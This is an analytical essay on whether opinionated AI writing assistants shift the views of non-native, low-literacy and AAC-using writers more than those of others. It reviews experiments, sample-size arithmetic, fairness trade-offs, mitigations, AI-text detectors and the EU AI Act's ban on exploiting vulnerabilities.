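Such an experiment would need many people, because even a simple version with two deadlines, two levels of proficiency and two stances has eight groups. Suppose a deadline increases the difference between the two assistants' effects by half a standard deviation more for one proficiency level than for the other. Detecting this with 80% probability would take about 250 people per group, or 2,000 in all. A difference that large might be realistic for the stance of the letters. Opinions shifted much less in the social media experiment, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 12,500 people in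 all, although using each person's earlier opinion in the analysis would reduce that number.

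## Whether accepting more suggestions means changing one's mind more

In the email experiment, non-native writers took more text from the assistant than native writers did. In other experiments, opinionated assistants shifted their users' opinions. It is tempting to combine these results and conclude that non-native writers change their minds more. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Non-native writers take more of their text from the assistant.
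2. If the assistant's text is slanted, the text they send is therefore more slanted.
3. The more slanted text people send, the more their own opinions move.
4. So the opinions of non-native writers move more.

The email experiment supports step 1, at least for short emails. Step 2 is almost true by definition, though it fails if the extra text consists of phrases like "please let me know". Step 3 lacks direct evidence, because participants in the co-writing experiments chose how much slanted text to accept.

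Jakesch and colleagues report that their assistant strongly influenced the people who often accepted its suggestions, and they take this as a sign that writing the text helped change opinions. But people who probably already agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions. Someone who has always liked social media will accept praise of it and then say in the survey that it is good for society. That person adds to the link between acceptance and opinion without having changed their mind.

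No experiment found so far tests whether language proficiency or literacy changes the size of the attitude shift, although one may exist in the journals on second-language writing. The argument is even weaker for people with low literacy, because step 1 also lacks a direct comparison.

### Reasons to expect a larger shift

The simplest reason to expect non-native writers to change their minds more is self-perception, the process by which people infer their opinions from their own behavior. When more of a letter's sentences come from the assistant, the writer has more text to mistake for evidence of their own opinions.

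Weaker readers may also check the text less well. A writer who misses the slant in a sentence has no reason to delete it or argue with it. However, the difference between groups may be small, because most people check very little, which leaves little room for weaker readers to check less. The British adults in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* left more than three quarters of the AI paragraphs unedited.

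Some people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* deferred to fluent prose, which might matter more. But trusting software to write good English is different from trusting it on whether to close a street. A shopkeeper could accept every grammar correction and still consider the assistant unreliable about deliveries.

The evidence on whether trusting AI makes people easier to persuade is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier experiments in which conversations with AI had less effect on people who distrusted it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, discussed below, found no such pattern.

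### Reasons to expect a smaller shift

Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results suggest that people who accepted no suggestions still changed their minds. If so, reading the suggestions may be enough to change someone's mind. In that case, two groups who read the same suggestions would change their views equally, however many each accepted.

Non-native writers may also feel less responsible for the text. After each email, Buschek and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel that I am the author of the email". Non-native speakers' odds of giving a higher rating were 0.42 times those of native speakers. For example, if 80% of native speakers agreed, about 63% of non-native speakers would. The typical answer in both groups was "agree", so most non-native speakers still saw themselves as the author.

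Non-native speakers were also more likely to say that the suggestions had changed their wording (odds ratio 2.04), though their typical answer was only "neutral", compared with "disagree" among native speakers. People who notice that "make the area safer" is not their own phrase may be less inclined to treat it as evidence of what they think, although a borrowed opinion is harder to notice than borrowed wording.

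A weaker sense of authorship could offset some of the effect that accepting more text has on people's opinions. Among all participants, those who accepted more suggestions felt less like the author (a rank correlation of −0.28). A person who lets the assistant write the whole letter knows they didn't write it. If people change their opinions because they feel they wrote the text, the shift might be largest among those who accept a moderate amount and add to it themselves.

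*Reactive Writers* gives a reason to expect that writers who accept more suggestions won't necessarily change their minds more. It draws on theories of self-persuasion, which hold that people find arguments more convincing when they produce or develop them themselves, especially if they feel in control. Its participants did feel in control. One recognised that the post had moved away from a neutral position but was untroubled, saying, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". A writer who struggles with English may accept a suggested sentence without developing it, because adding an example from their own life means writing another sentence in English. On this theory, their letter would be as slanted as anyone else's, but they would have done less to persuade themselves.

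### Thinking in a foreign language

Some research on bilinguals suggests that people reason differently in a foreign language. In 2012, Keysar, Hayakawa and An gave people a well-known choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. In their first language, people tend to prefer the certain outcome when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when the same options are described in terms of lives lost. In a foreign language, the wording made much less difference. The usual explanation is that people react less emotionally in a foreign language.

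If this applied to writing assistants, it would protect second-language writers. A phrase like "more welcoming for families" persuades partly because it sounds warm, and a Polish speaker might feel less of that warmth in English.

But the effect does not extend to every kind of judgment. In 2018, Vives, Aparici and Costa found that using a foreign language did not reduce two other common biases, including the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. In 2019, Mækelæ and Pfuhl found that language made no difference to deliberate reasoning. These results limit the scope of the effect but do not refute the original experiment. The tasks also differ greatly from co-writing, since participants answered a question somebody else had written and did not present the wording as their own.

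AI can also persuade people in languages other than English. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) ran an experiment entirely in Hebrew with 200 people, who either read paragraphs about disputed civil policies or discussed the policies over Telegram. Opinions changed significantly in every condition, and about as much whether the arguments came from a language model or a person. However, the experiment did not compare a first language with a second, so it can't show whether second-language speakers respond differently.

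*Mind the Gap!* (2025) comes closer to the right design. Bilingual participants wrote advertisements for the conservation charity WWF in English and Spanish with an AI assistant. Eight native speakers of each language wrote in English first, and eight of each wrote in Spanish first. The researchers then measured how persuasive the advertisements were by letting other people divide money between themselves and the charity. To test attitude shift, they would also have needed to ask the writers what they thought of WWF before and after writing.

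*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises what appears to be the same project. Using a language model in a language it handles less well changed how much people later relied on its suggestions in English, but not how persuasive the resulting text was. So a difference in reliance need not lead to a difference in later outcomes, although the outcome measured here was the effect on readers, not on writers.

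### Education, knowledge and trust

Researchers have more often asked whether education or knowledge protects people from AI persuasion. Neither measures literacy or English proficiency, but a strong result would at least show that some groups are easier to persuade than others.

Two studies differ on whether people's knowledge of a topic affects how much biased AI sways them. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), about 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with a version of GPT-3.5 that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or was neutral. The topics included covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four in five participants began by asking what the topic was. The results did not change when the researchers looked only at people who had known nothing about the topics. *AI summaries in online search influence users'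 attitudes* (2025) found that the effect of slanted search summaries varied with people's familiarity with the issue and their trust in AI.

People who know more about AI may be less easily swayed by it. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted their views less on topics that conservatives usually support. But only 49 Democrats described themselves this way, and the evidence for this difference was weaker or absent elsewhere in the study. People who rate their own knowledge highly may also differ in other ways, such as being more confident in their opinions.

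*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a stricter test, because its researchers chose the characteristics in advance and corrected for the number of comparisons. They examined five characteristics in 1,523 people: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics and the range of news people followed. None made a significant difference to persuasion after correction. Before correction, political interest seemed to increase persuasion under one kind of instruction to the model and reduce it under another, as often happens with chance findings.

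Education itself has received less attention. The researchers in the GPT-3.5 experiment added participants' demographic characteristics to their analysis and found no significant change, but this is a weak test because 300 people are too few to compare the shifts of different groups precisely. Jakesch and colleagues also recorded education, and 57% of their participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They leave the role of users' traits to later research, but their published data could be used to check whether the shift differed between graduates and others.

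Nobody appears to have found a large and consistent difference between groups, but all of these studies could easily have missed a modest one.

### Debating a chatbot and writing with an assistant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading AI-written text or talking with a chatbot. In a conversation, users know which arguments came from the chatbot, but an inline suggestion continues their own sentence, so they have to decide whether to say it themselves.

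Warnings appear to work differently in the two settings. Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model set up to change their minds, either GPT-4.1 on housing policy or Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions. Some people first read a short notice that such models can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) but did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) also found that people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after a treatment that made it seem politically biased.

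In the co-writing experiment with GPT-4, by contrast, Dolan reports that telling people about the bias made no detectable difference. One plausible reason is that a warning prompts people to resist another speaker, but they have less to resist when they are choosing their own words. The experiments also used different warnings, topics and models, so the setting may not be the only cause. Still, a trait that makes people wary in a debate may not protect them much when they write.

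A chatbot's influence may also come from a different source than an inline suggestion's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. With one kind of instruction, a version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, while a ten-word inline suggestion has room for one at most.

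If a chatbot persuades people in a debate mainly by giving them information, it could be less persuasive to a person with limited English, who would take in fewer of its claims. A writing assistant's influence would depend less on comprehension, because it supplies sentences that the person uses as their own. The same person could then be less susceptible than average to a chatbot and more susceptible to a writing assistant.

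The two settings can nevertheless produce shifts of similar size. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) asked 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the favourable writing assistant that Jakesch and colleagues tested on the same subject. Three weeks later, the chatbot's shift was still 0.10, so the effect of a writing assistant may also fade slowly, though nobody has measured this.

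The main experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that more exposure doesn't necessarily mean more influence. For eight weeks, their chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The average shift was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation openly devoted to the subject.

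In the quiet version, four in ten participants never encountered the subject. Those who did saw a median of 54 words per conversation that named it, compared with 212 in the open debate. Answering a council consultation with an assistant is closer to the open debate in one respect, because every suggestion concerns the disputed issue. The quiet version is more like using an assistant that occasionally adds a slanted phrase to an unrelated email.

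Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would have to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Yet the people with more openings did not change their views more.

This is weak evidence against a link between exposure and opinion. The average effect was so small that, even if the shift rose in proportion to exposure, the top and bottom thirds would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, or roughly 0.01 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The researchers estimated −0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.038, so proportional growth fits their data about as well as no growth.

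### What a larger share of text would mean

In the email experiment, suggestions supplied about 32% of the words in native speakers' emails and about 47% in non-native speakers' emails. How much this difference matters for opinions depends on what causes opinions to shift.

The formula for counting assistant words helps to separate exposure from acceptance. Across the three lengths of list, each accepted phrase added about 2.2 words to the finished email. The share kept drops out, because the acceptance rates already allow for deletions:

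**native: 55 lists shown × 12% × 2.2 words ≈ 14.5 words**

**non-native: 57 lists shown × 17% × 2.2 words ≈ 21.4 words**

The list counts of 55 and 57 are inferred from the averages rather than reported by the researchers, and the true difference in exposure could be larger.

The table covers a hypothetical case in which the emails were about the street closure, the assistant favoured it, and native speakers' opinions shifted by 0.20 standard deviations, roughly as in the social media experiment. It gives the shift for non-native speakers under three assumptions.

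| What causes the shift | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of text from the assistant | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| The number of suggestions shown | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| The share of text, counted 40% less because of weaker authorship | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

In the top row, the shift grows in proportion to the text, so it is 47/32 times as large for non-native speakers. In the middle row, the shift depends only on exposure, and the gap almost disappears. If non-native writers had seen enough additional suggestions to account for all their extra words, the middle row would match the top row.

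The bottom row assumes that each word from the assistant has 40% less effect on a non-native writer's opinion, because the writer feels less ownership of it. The 40% is invented, and the odds ratio of 0.42 can't be converted into such a figure. The break-even point does not depend on the 40%. If the assistant's words have less than 68% (32/47) of their usual effect on non-native writers, they shift less than native speakers despite accepting more suggestions.

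Under all three assumptions, the council would receive more slanted letters from non-native writers, whatever those writers thought afterwards.

### Why ordinary experiments would miss the gap

The largest gap in the table is about 0.1 standard deviations, and few experiments could detect it. With equal groups, the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success, the total number of people needed is approximately:

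**to detect a shift of size d: 31.4 / d²**

**to detect a difference of size g between two groups' shifts: 125.6 / g²**

Detecting a shift of 0.2 requires 785 people, half with the assistant and half without. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between native and non-native writers requires about 12,500, or 16 times as many.

The gap is half the size of the shift, so detecting it takes four times as many participants. The rest of the increase comes from comparing two shifts. Each estimate uses only half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

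Detecting a gap takes more participants when the groups are unequal in size. Only 13% of the participants in the email experiment rated their English at B1 or below. With that mixture, detecting the same gap between those writers and everyone else would take nearly 28,000 people. So a finding of no significant difference between groups in an experiment with 1,500 participants shows only that the difference is not very large.

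Studies can use far fewer people if they ask about opinions beforehand, because this removes much of the ordinary variation between participants. The main estimate by Velez and colleagues had a standard error of 0.018, while a simple comparison of groups the same size would have given about 0.040. This extra precision presumably came from taking earlier answers into account, and is equivalent to having about five times as many participants. The same improvement would reduce the required sample from 12,500 people to about 2,600.

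Researchers could also compare two assistants with opposite slants, rather than one assistant with none. If each assistant shifts non-native writers 0.1 more than native writers in its own direction, the gap between groups becomes 0.2, and the number of participants needed falls to about 650. That is less than half the number Jakesch and colleagues recruited, although half of the participants would have to be non-native writers with a wide enough range of English proficiency.

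Such an experiment could distinguish the top row of the table from the other two. Even with both improvements, it would need about 16,000 people to distinguish a gap of −0.02 from no gap.

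## Designing assistants that are fair and safe for these users

Nobody has yet shown that writing assistants change non-native writers' minds more than native writers', but companies already have to decide how their assistants will treat these writers. Withdrawing an assistant is the simplest way to remove its influence, but the people it may influence most may also benefit most from using it.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, particularly among international applicants, and mostly in grammar, style and clarity. These gains matter because readers judge people by their English. Claudia Taubenheim, a research integrity consultant whose first language is German, describes a study in which abstracts in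 native-like English got higher ratings for scientific quality than abstracts presenting identical research in less native-like English. Without an assistant, the shopkeeper might send the council a letter that officers take less seriously, or no letter at all.

### Three standards of fairness

One standard of fairness is equal acceptance, meaning each group accepts the same share of suggestions. Another is equal stance shift, where the assistant moves each group's opinions by the same amount. A third is equal net benefit, where each group gains equally after subtracting harms from benefits.

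The invented numbers below show how these standards can conflict. Each cell gives the average for native speakers, then the average for non-native speakers. Net benefit is minutes saved, minus one minute for every 0.05 standard deviations of stance shift.

| Design | Acceptance rate | Stance shift | Minutes saved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15% / 15% | 0.10 / 0.20 | 2 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
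| Q | 15% / 25% | 0.10 / 0.10 | 2 / 10 | 0 / 8 |
| R | 20% / 10% | 0.10 / 0.20 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 2 |

Design P meets only the first standard, Q only the second and R only the third. Equal acceptance is the easiest standard to measure but the least useful, because P has equal acceptance rates and still shifts non-native writers twice as far as native writers. Under Q, non-native writers accept more suggestions, perhaps because they need more help with wording, and this does them no harm. R makes the benefits equal partly by giving non-native writers a quarter of what they would get from Q.

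An assistant that nobody can switch on would meet all three standards, so equality cannot be the only aim. A better rule would be to limit stance shift for every group, then choose the design within that limit that helps people most. Only Q meets a limit of 0.10.

The rule also needs to define a harmful shift, since a writer may change their mind because of a good argument. One test is to give similar people an assistant with the opposite slant. If their opinions move the other way, the shift depends on which assistant they happened to get.

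### Warnings

Warning people is easy, but two research teams found that it did not work. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion, Dolan reports. The researchers had expected the advance warning to help because similar measures had worked against misinformation. But most participants completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them, so they had little reason to act on a warning.

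The later message's failure is more worrying because by then participants knew the suggestions had been slanted and could have corrected for it, but their opinions stayed where the assistant had moved them.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested warnings about how readers would see the writer. They had 669 British adults follow the main experiment's procedure, but most also had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. One version of the message said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another mentioned only effects that writers like, such as clearer text, and a third combined the two.

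Without a message, people edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. None of the messages significantly changed either figure. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise in editing from 23% to 28%, but even with that rise, people would still have left most paragraphs unedited.

Röttger and colleagues tested only general messages, which is not enough evidence to infer, as they do, that measures aimed at users cannot stop unwelcome distortions. A shopkeeper who reads that AI "tends to" exaggerate still has to find the exaggerated sentence, in English. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues wonder whether a warning has to appear beside the slanted suggestion, but have not tested this.

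### Changing the text before the writer sees it

A company can also try to correct the text itself. In another experiment, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues had AI models write paragraphs from people's lists of reasons. They first added a 113-word instruction in which they told the models that AI makes opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asked them to preserve the writer's position. With the instruction, readers rated the AI versions 6.2 points more extreme than people's own paragraphs, compared with 7.4 points without it. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and about five sixths of the distortion remained.

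A more elaborate method, called reranking, worked better. The software generated ten versions of each paragraph and picked one using two scoring models, which the researchers had trained on readers' ratings from the main experiment. One model predicted the stance that readers would see in each AI version (*s*). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the stance that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph (*t*). Both used a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The software then calculated how much more extreme each version was than the target:

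**d = |s − 50| − |t − 50|**

It scored each version by multiplying the size of *d* by 0.688 if the version was more extreme or by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then chose the version with the lowest score. The weights reflect how many writers in the main experiment had objected to each kind of change.

Suppose the shopkeeper's reasons against the street closure give a target of 30, on a scale where 50 is neutral. A version at 24 is 6 points too extreme and scores 4.1, while a version at 38 is 8 points too moderate and scores 3.6. The software chooses the version at 38 because its score is lower.

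The formula compares only distances from the middle, so a paragraph at 70 would count as a perfect match for a target of 30, even though they are on opposite sides. Models rarely change sides when they have a clear list of reasons. But if the shopkeeper's notes express only a faint objection, at 45, mild support at 55 would also count as a perfect match. Adding a penalty for crossing the middle would fix this.

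Reranking reduced the distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Reranking also removed about 27% of the assistant's effect on how clear and confident the writer seemed, and about 17% of its effect on how knowledgeable they seemed. Readers tend to see the same people as extreme, confident and clear, so it is hard to change one impression without changing the others.

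Losing some clarity may matter little to a fluent writer but more to a second-language writer, who may use the tool mainly for clarity. The scoring models could also work less well for second-language writers. In tests, the model that read people's lists of reasons was off by 9.3 points on average, more than the distortion it was meant to correct. If it makes more errors on notes in weak English, reranking will move those writers' letters towards the wrong target.

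Writers may have liked the uncorrected text partly for its exaggerated confidence, so the drop in preference does not prove that the corrected text is worse. The drop still gives companies a commercial reason not to use reranking. The experiment measured only how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions shifted less.

### Changing when suggestions appear

Other remedies change the interface. The trials described earlier with second-language writers, people with dyslexia and AAC users give some idea of the disadvantages each change would have for these users, but they did not test whether the changes reduce the assistant's effect on opinions.

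An assistant could show suggestions only on request, so that writers who already had a plan would see fewer unwanted ideas. People who struggle with the language would probably still ask often, as the Korean pupils did, but they could first write down what they wanted to say. In the puzzle experiments under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed bad advice less often than those who saw the advice first.

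A rule that everyone must ask for suggestions would burden AAC users more than anyone else. Someone who types with a switch must make extra presses for every request, and constant prediction may be the only way they can keep up with a conversation.

Longer delays before suggestions appear also affect people unequally. Someone typing five words a minute enters a character about every 2.4 seconds, so with a delay of three quarters of a second they would see a suggestion after almost every letter. If the delay were three seconds, they would see hardly any while typing steadily, although they may need suggestions most. A touch typist would notice much less difference between the two delays. The software could instead learn each person's usual gap between keystrokes and wait for a pause several times as long.

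Even a longer delay would not help every second-language writer. It stops suggestions from appearing during short pauses, but someone searching for an English phrase may stop for ten seconds and see the suggestion anyway. If native speakers take shorter pauses, the delay could reduce their exposure more and widen the gap between the groups.

### Fewer suggestions or opposing ones

Showing one phrase instead of several might narrow the gap in acceptance, since the difference was clear in the email experiment only with longer lists. But a single phrase doesn't show the writer that the sentence could go another way. If the shopkeeper types "Closing the street to cars would", an assistant could offer both "make the area safer for families" and "make deliveries harder for local shops", which would show the choice of stance without a separate warning.

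Two opposing suggestions take longer to read than one, which would burden eye-gaze users and people with dyslexia most. They could also make a settled question look open, or push someone with a clear view towards an essay that covers both sides.

Alternatively, the assistant could help with wording but stop before the writer takes a side. It could still complete "I am writing about the proposed" but offer nothing after "would". This protects the writer's opinion but withholds help where the shopkeeper got stuck. A short question, such as "What would the closure change for you?", might be better, especially if the shopkeeper could answer in Polish.

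### Helping people check a rewrite

An assistant that rewrites a draft can compare the new version with the old one. In the experiment with COVID-19 advice, questions and answers in a language people knew helped them more than highlighted errors in text they could not read. For the shopkeeper, the assistant could mark only the changes that affect meaning and explain them in Polish: "You wrote that deliveries might arrive late, but in the new letter I wrote that they will."

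Plain back-translation is easier to provide because it doesn't require software that identifies the important changes, but it can hide a change of tone. An explanation in the user's first language can address tone directly, for example by stating what "While I welcome the plan" implies. However, a model also writes the explanation, and people may trust it when it is wrong.

These aids would give native speakers with low literacy more text to read. Having the assistant read the marked changes aloud, one at a time, might help, although people with dyslexia have not tested this.

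Near a deadline, checking suggestions leaves writers less time to write, so a tool that flags every comma could make them rely on it more. It should show only the few changes that could alter what the council understands.

### Testing for unequal effects

A company can learn a good deal about whether its assistant treats groups differently without asking all its users about their first language, disabilities and political opinions. Many people would reasonably refuse to answer such questions.

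The company could first test the assistant on letters written for the purpose, rather than on users' own texts. Paid volunteers with different levels of English would write letters expressing the same fixed positions, such as "oppose the closure because of deliveries". The assistant would rewrite the letters, and readers who did not know which version was which would rate the stance of each. If the stance changed more in letters by B1 writers than in letters by native speakers, the fault would lie at least partly in the software. Real writers are important because a model asked to imitate weak English may produce a caricature.

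This test cannot show which rewrites people would accept. To find that out, the company could recruit a separate panel whose members agree to take a language test and report their opinions before and after writing. Under the favourable assumptions in the previous section, about 650 people would be enough to detect the largest gap considered there.

Ordinary users could also contribute without revealing their group for certain. Suppose each person's device records whether English is their first language but reverses the answer at random a quarter of the time before sending it. Nobody can then be sure about any individual. If the two groups are equally large, the measured gap will be half the true gap:

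**0.75g − 0.25g = 0.5g**

The company can double the result to estimate *g*, but it needs four times as many people for the same precision. That is easy for a service with millions of users but hard for a small maker of communication aids. The method protects the group label but not the letter, so the device should also calculate the outcome, such as the share of suggested words kept, and send that number instead of the letter.

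Similarly, Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary. One condition is that they could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data.

Whatever method a company uses, if it finds "no significant difference", it should also publish the range of gaps between groups that its data can't rule out, since a test with 50 non-native writers could miss a large gap.

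### What AI detectors do to these writers

Even a well-designed assistant can harm its users if readers penalize them for using it. Earlier research found that detectors often misclassified non-native speakers' writing as AI text, but results from 2026 are more mixed.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT's release. The detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the manuscripts as AI-generated. Professional human editing reduced false alarms from 16.7% to 7.6% with one detector but raised them from 25.2% to 31.6% with another.

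The study had no native-speaker manuscripts for comparison, so it does not show that the detectors were biased against non-native writers. A detector that flags every manuscript would probably flag many by native speakers too. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

The leading commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the years before ChatGPT, and they saw no sign that it falsely flagged international applicants more often.

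*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that errors are worst for students who learned English later. Both findings can be true, because the error rate depends on the tool and the text, including its length. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found more false positives for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The shopkeeper's letter has eighty words. In Chambers and Kelley's own test, a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by probably autistic writers and 1.5% of others.

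A detector that correctly identifies AI use can also be unfair if it treats a letter that AI helped put into better English the same as one that AI wrote alone. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of them. When the researchers put AI-written text through a tool designed to evade detection, the two detectors caught less than 4% of it. A person who openly uses AI to polish their own work could therefore face more suspicion than someone who sets out to deceive. However, the researchers asked for more than grammar correction, and they did not test multilingual writers separately.

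Suppose 500 native and 500 non-native residents write to a council, and 40% of the first group and 70% of the second improve their letters with AI. If a detector flags 64% of the improved letters and none of the others, it will flag 128 native and 224 non-native writers. Every flag is correct, but 75% more non-native than native writers come under suspicion.

The admissions study shows how such suspicion can hurt applicants. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme prohibited AI but did not use detectors. After adjusting for hundreds of details in the applications, Isley and colleagues estimated that in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. Unrecorded differences between applicants could explain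 some of this. But in a separate test, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. GPTZero classified about two-thirds of those suspected essays as AI-written.

### Disclosure

Rules that require writers to disclose AI use also put second-language authors at a disadvantage. According to Taubenheim, most publishers allow AI for light editing if authors declare it. Second-language authors therefore have to choose between weaker English and a statement that may put readers off, a choice that native speakers who need no help don't face.

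The EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They require AI-generated text to be marked, except when the tool helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the meaning of what the user supplied. The exception is sensible, but it depends on how much the tool changed, and the writer may be the person least able to judge that.

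A more useful disclosure would describe the help, for example "I wrote this in Polish and translated it with software." The council would then know where misunderstandings might arise, and an officer could ask for the original. Taubenheim advises non-native authors to keep early drafts and records of AI assistance, and Karr and colleagues want institutions to look at drafting history before accusing anyone. Because keeping these records is extra work, the assistant should do it automatically and let the writer decide whether to share them. Councils could remove part of the problem by accepting letters in other languages and arranging the translation themselves.

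### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in certain ways. It would not protect a shopkeeper writing to a council in Britain, but it could apply if the shopkeeper were writing a similar letter in Dublin. The ban covers vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", but it does not list language proficiency or low literacy.

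Some of these writers may still qualify on other grounds. *Recital 29* in the Act's preamble lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of those in a specific social or economic situation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add migrants and refugees, who often lack a stable legal status. A recent refugee with little English might therefore qualify, but a well-paid French engineer who writes poor English probably would not.

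The Commission defines disability as a long-term impairment that interacts with other barriers to limit someone's participation in society. This would cover many AAC users and could cover people with dyslexia. Time pressure would probably not count, because anyone can experience it, and the Commission excludes loneliness for that reason.

The person must belong to one of these groups, and the system must exploit the vulnerability with the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour. The exploitation must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission has in mind serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, and one of its examples is a chatbot that pushes discontented migrants towards violent extremism. A slightly more favourable letter about a street closure falls far short of such harm. A changed fact in a claim for housing benefit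 might cause enough financial harm, but a simple error would not show that the system had exploited anyone.

A company can break the rule without intending harm. But the European Commission says that accidental bias in training data should not automatically count as exploitation of people in a difficult social or economic situation. It can count if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does not act. This gives companies a reason not to test for unequal effects, because what they learn could make them liable. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring such tests, so that companies gained nothing by avoiding them.

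The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Amendments to the EU AI Act in July 2026 added two bans to Article 5, but these cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement a year after the original bans took effect in February 2025. The ban therefore offers little protection to most people who write with an assistant in a second language.

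### Whether special protection is patronising

The Commission justifies the ban partly by saying that members of the listed groups are generally less able to recognise or resist manipulation. A Portuguese professor writing in English, or an AAC user with perfect command of the language, could fairly find this insulting. It would be worse if an assistant detected a foreign turn of phrase and silently switched to a restricted mode, and the professor got less help because of an unproven weakness.

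One reply is that vulnerability can come from a person's situation rather than a lack of ability. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2024) notes that other parts of the Act link vulnerability to dependence, for example when migrants depend on public authorities' decisions. The shopkeeper is in a similar position when an assistant supplies the only English version of the letter. A native English speaker who knows no Polish would be just as dependent when writing to a council in Warsaw.

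This reply supports basing protections on what people are doing. Whenever an assistant rewrites or translates a whole letter, it could offer to compare the new version's meaning with the original's, without guessing who the writer is. Native speakers would benefit too, since most of those in the experiments didn't notice a slant. This approach also answers the complaint about restricted modes, because everyone would have the same tools and could turn them off.

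Protections are harder to justify when they slow people down. A check that takes a touch typist three seconds may take an eye-gaze user so long that they miss their turn in the conversation. In the joke experiment, some AAC users preferred the interface that wrote whole jokes for them, although it gave them little control. People who know that an assistant has a slant and can easily change the setting may reasonably choose speed. The company should still limit the slant, because doing so requires no extra keystrokes from the user.
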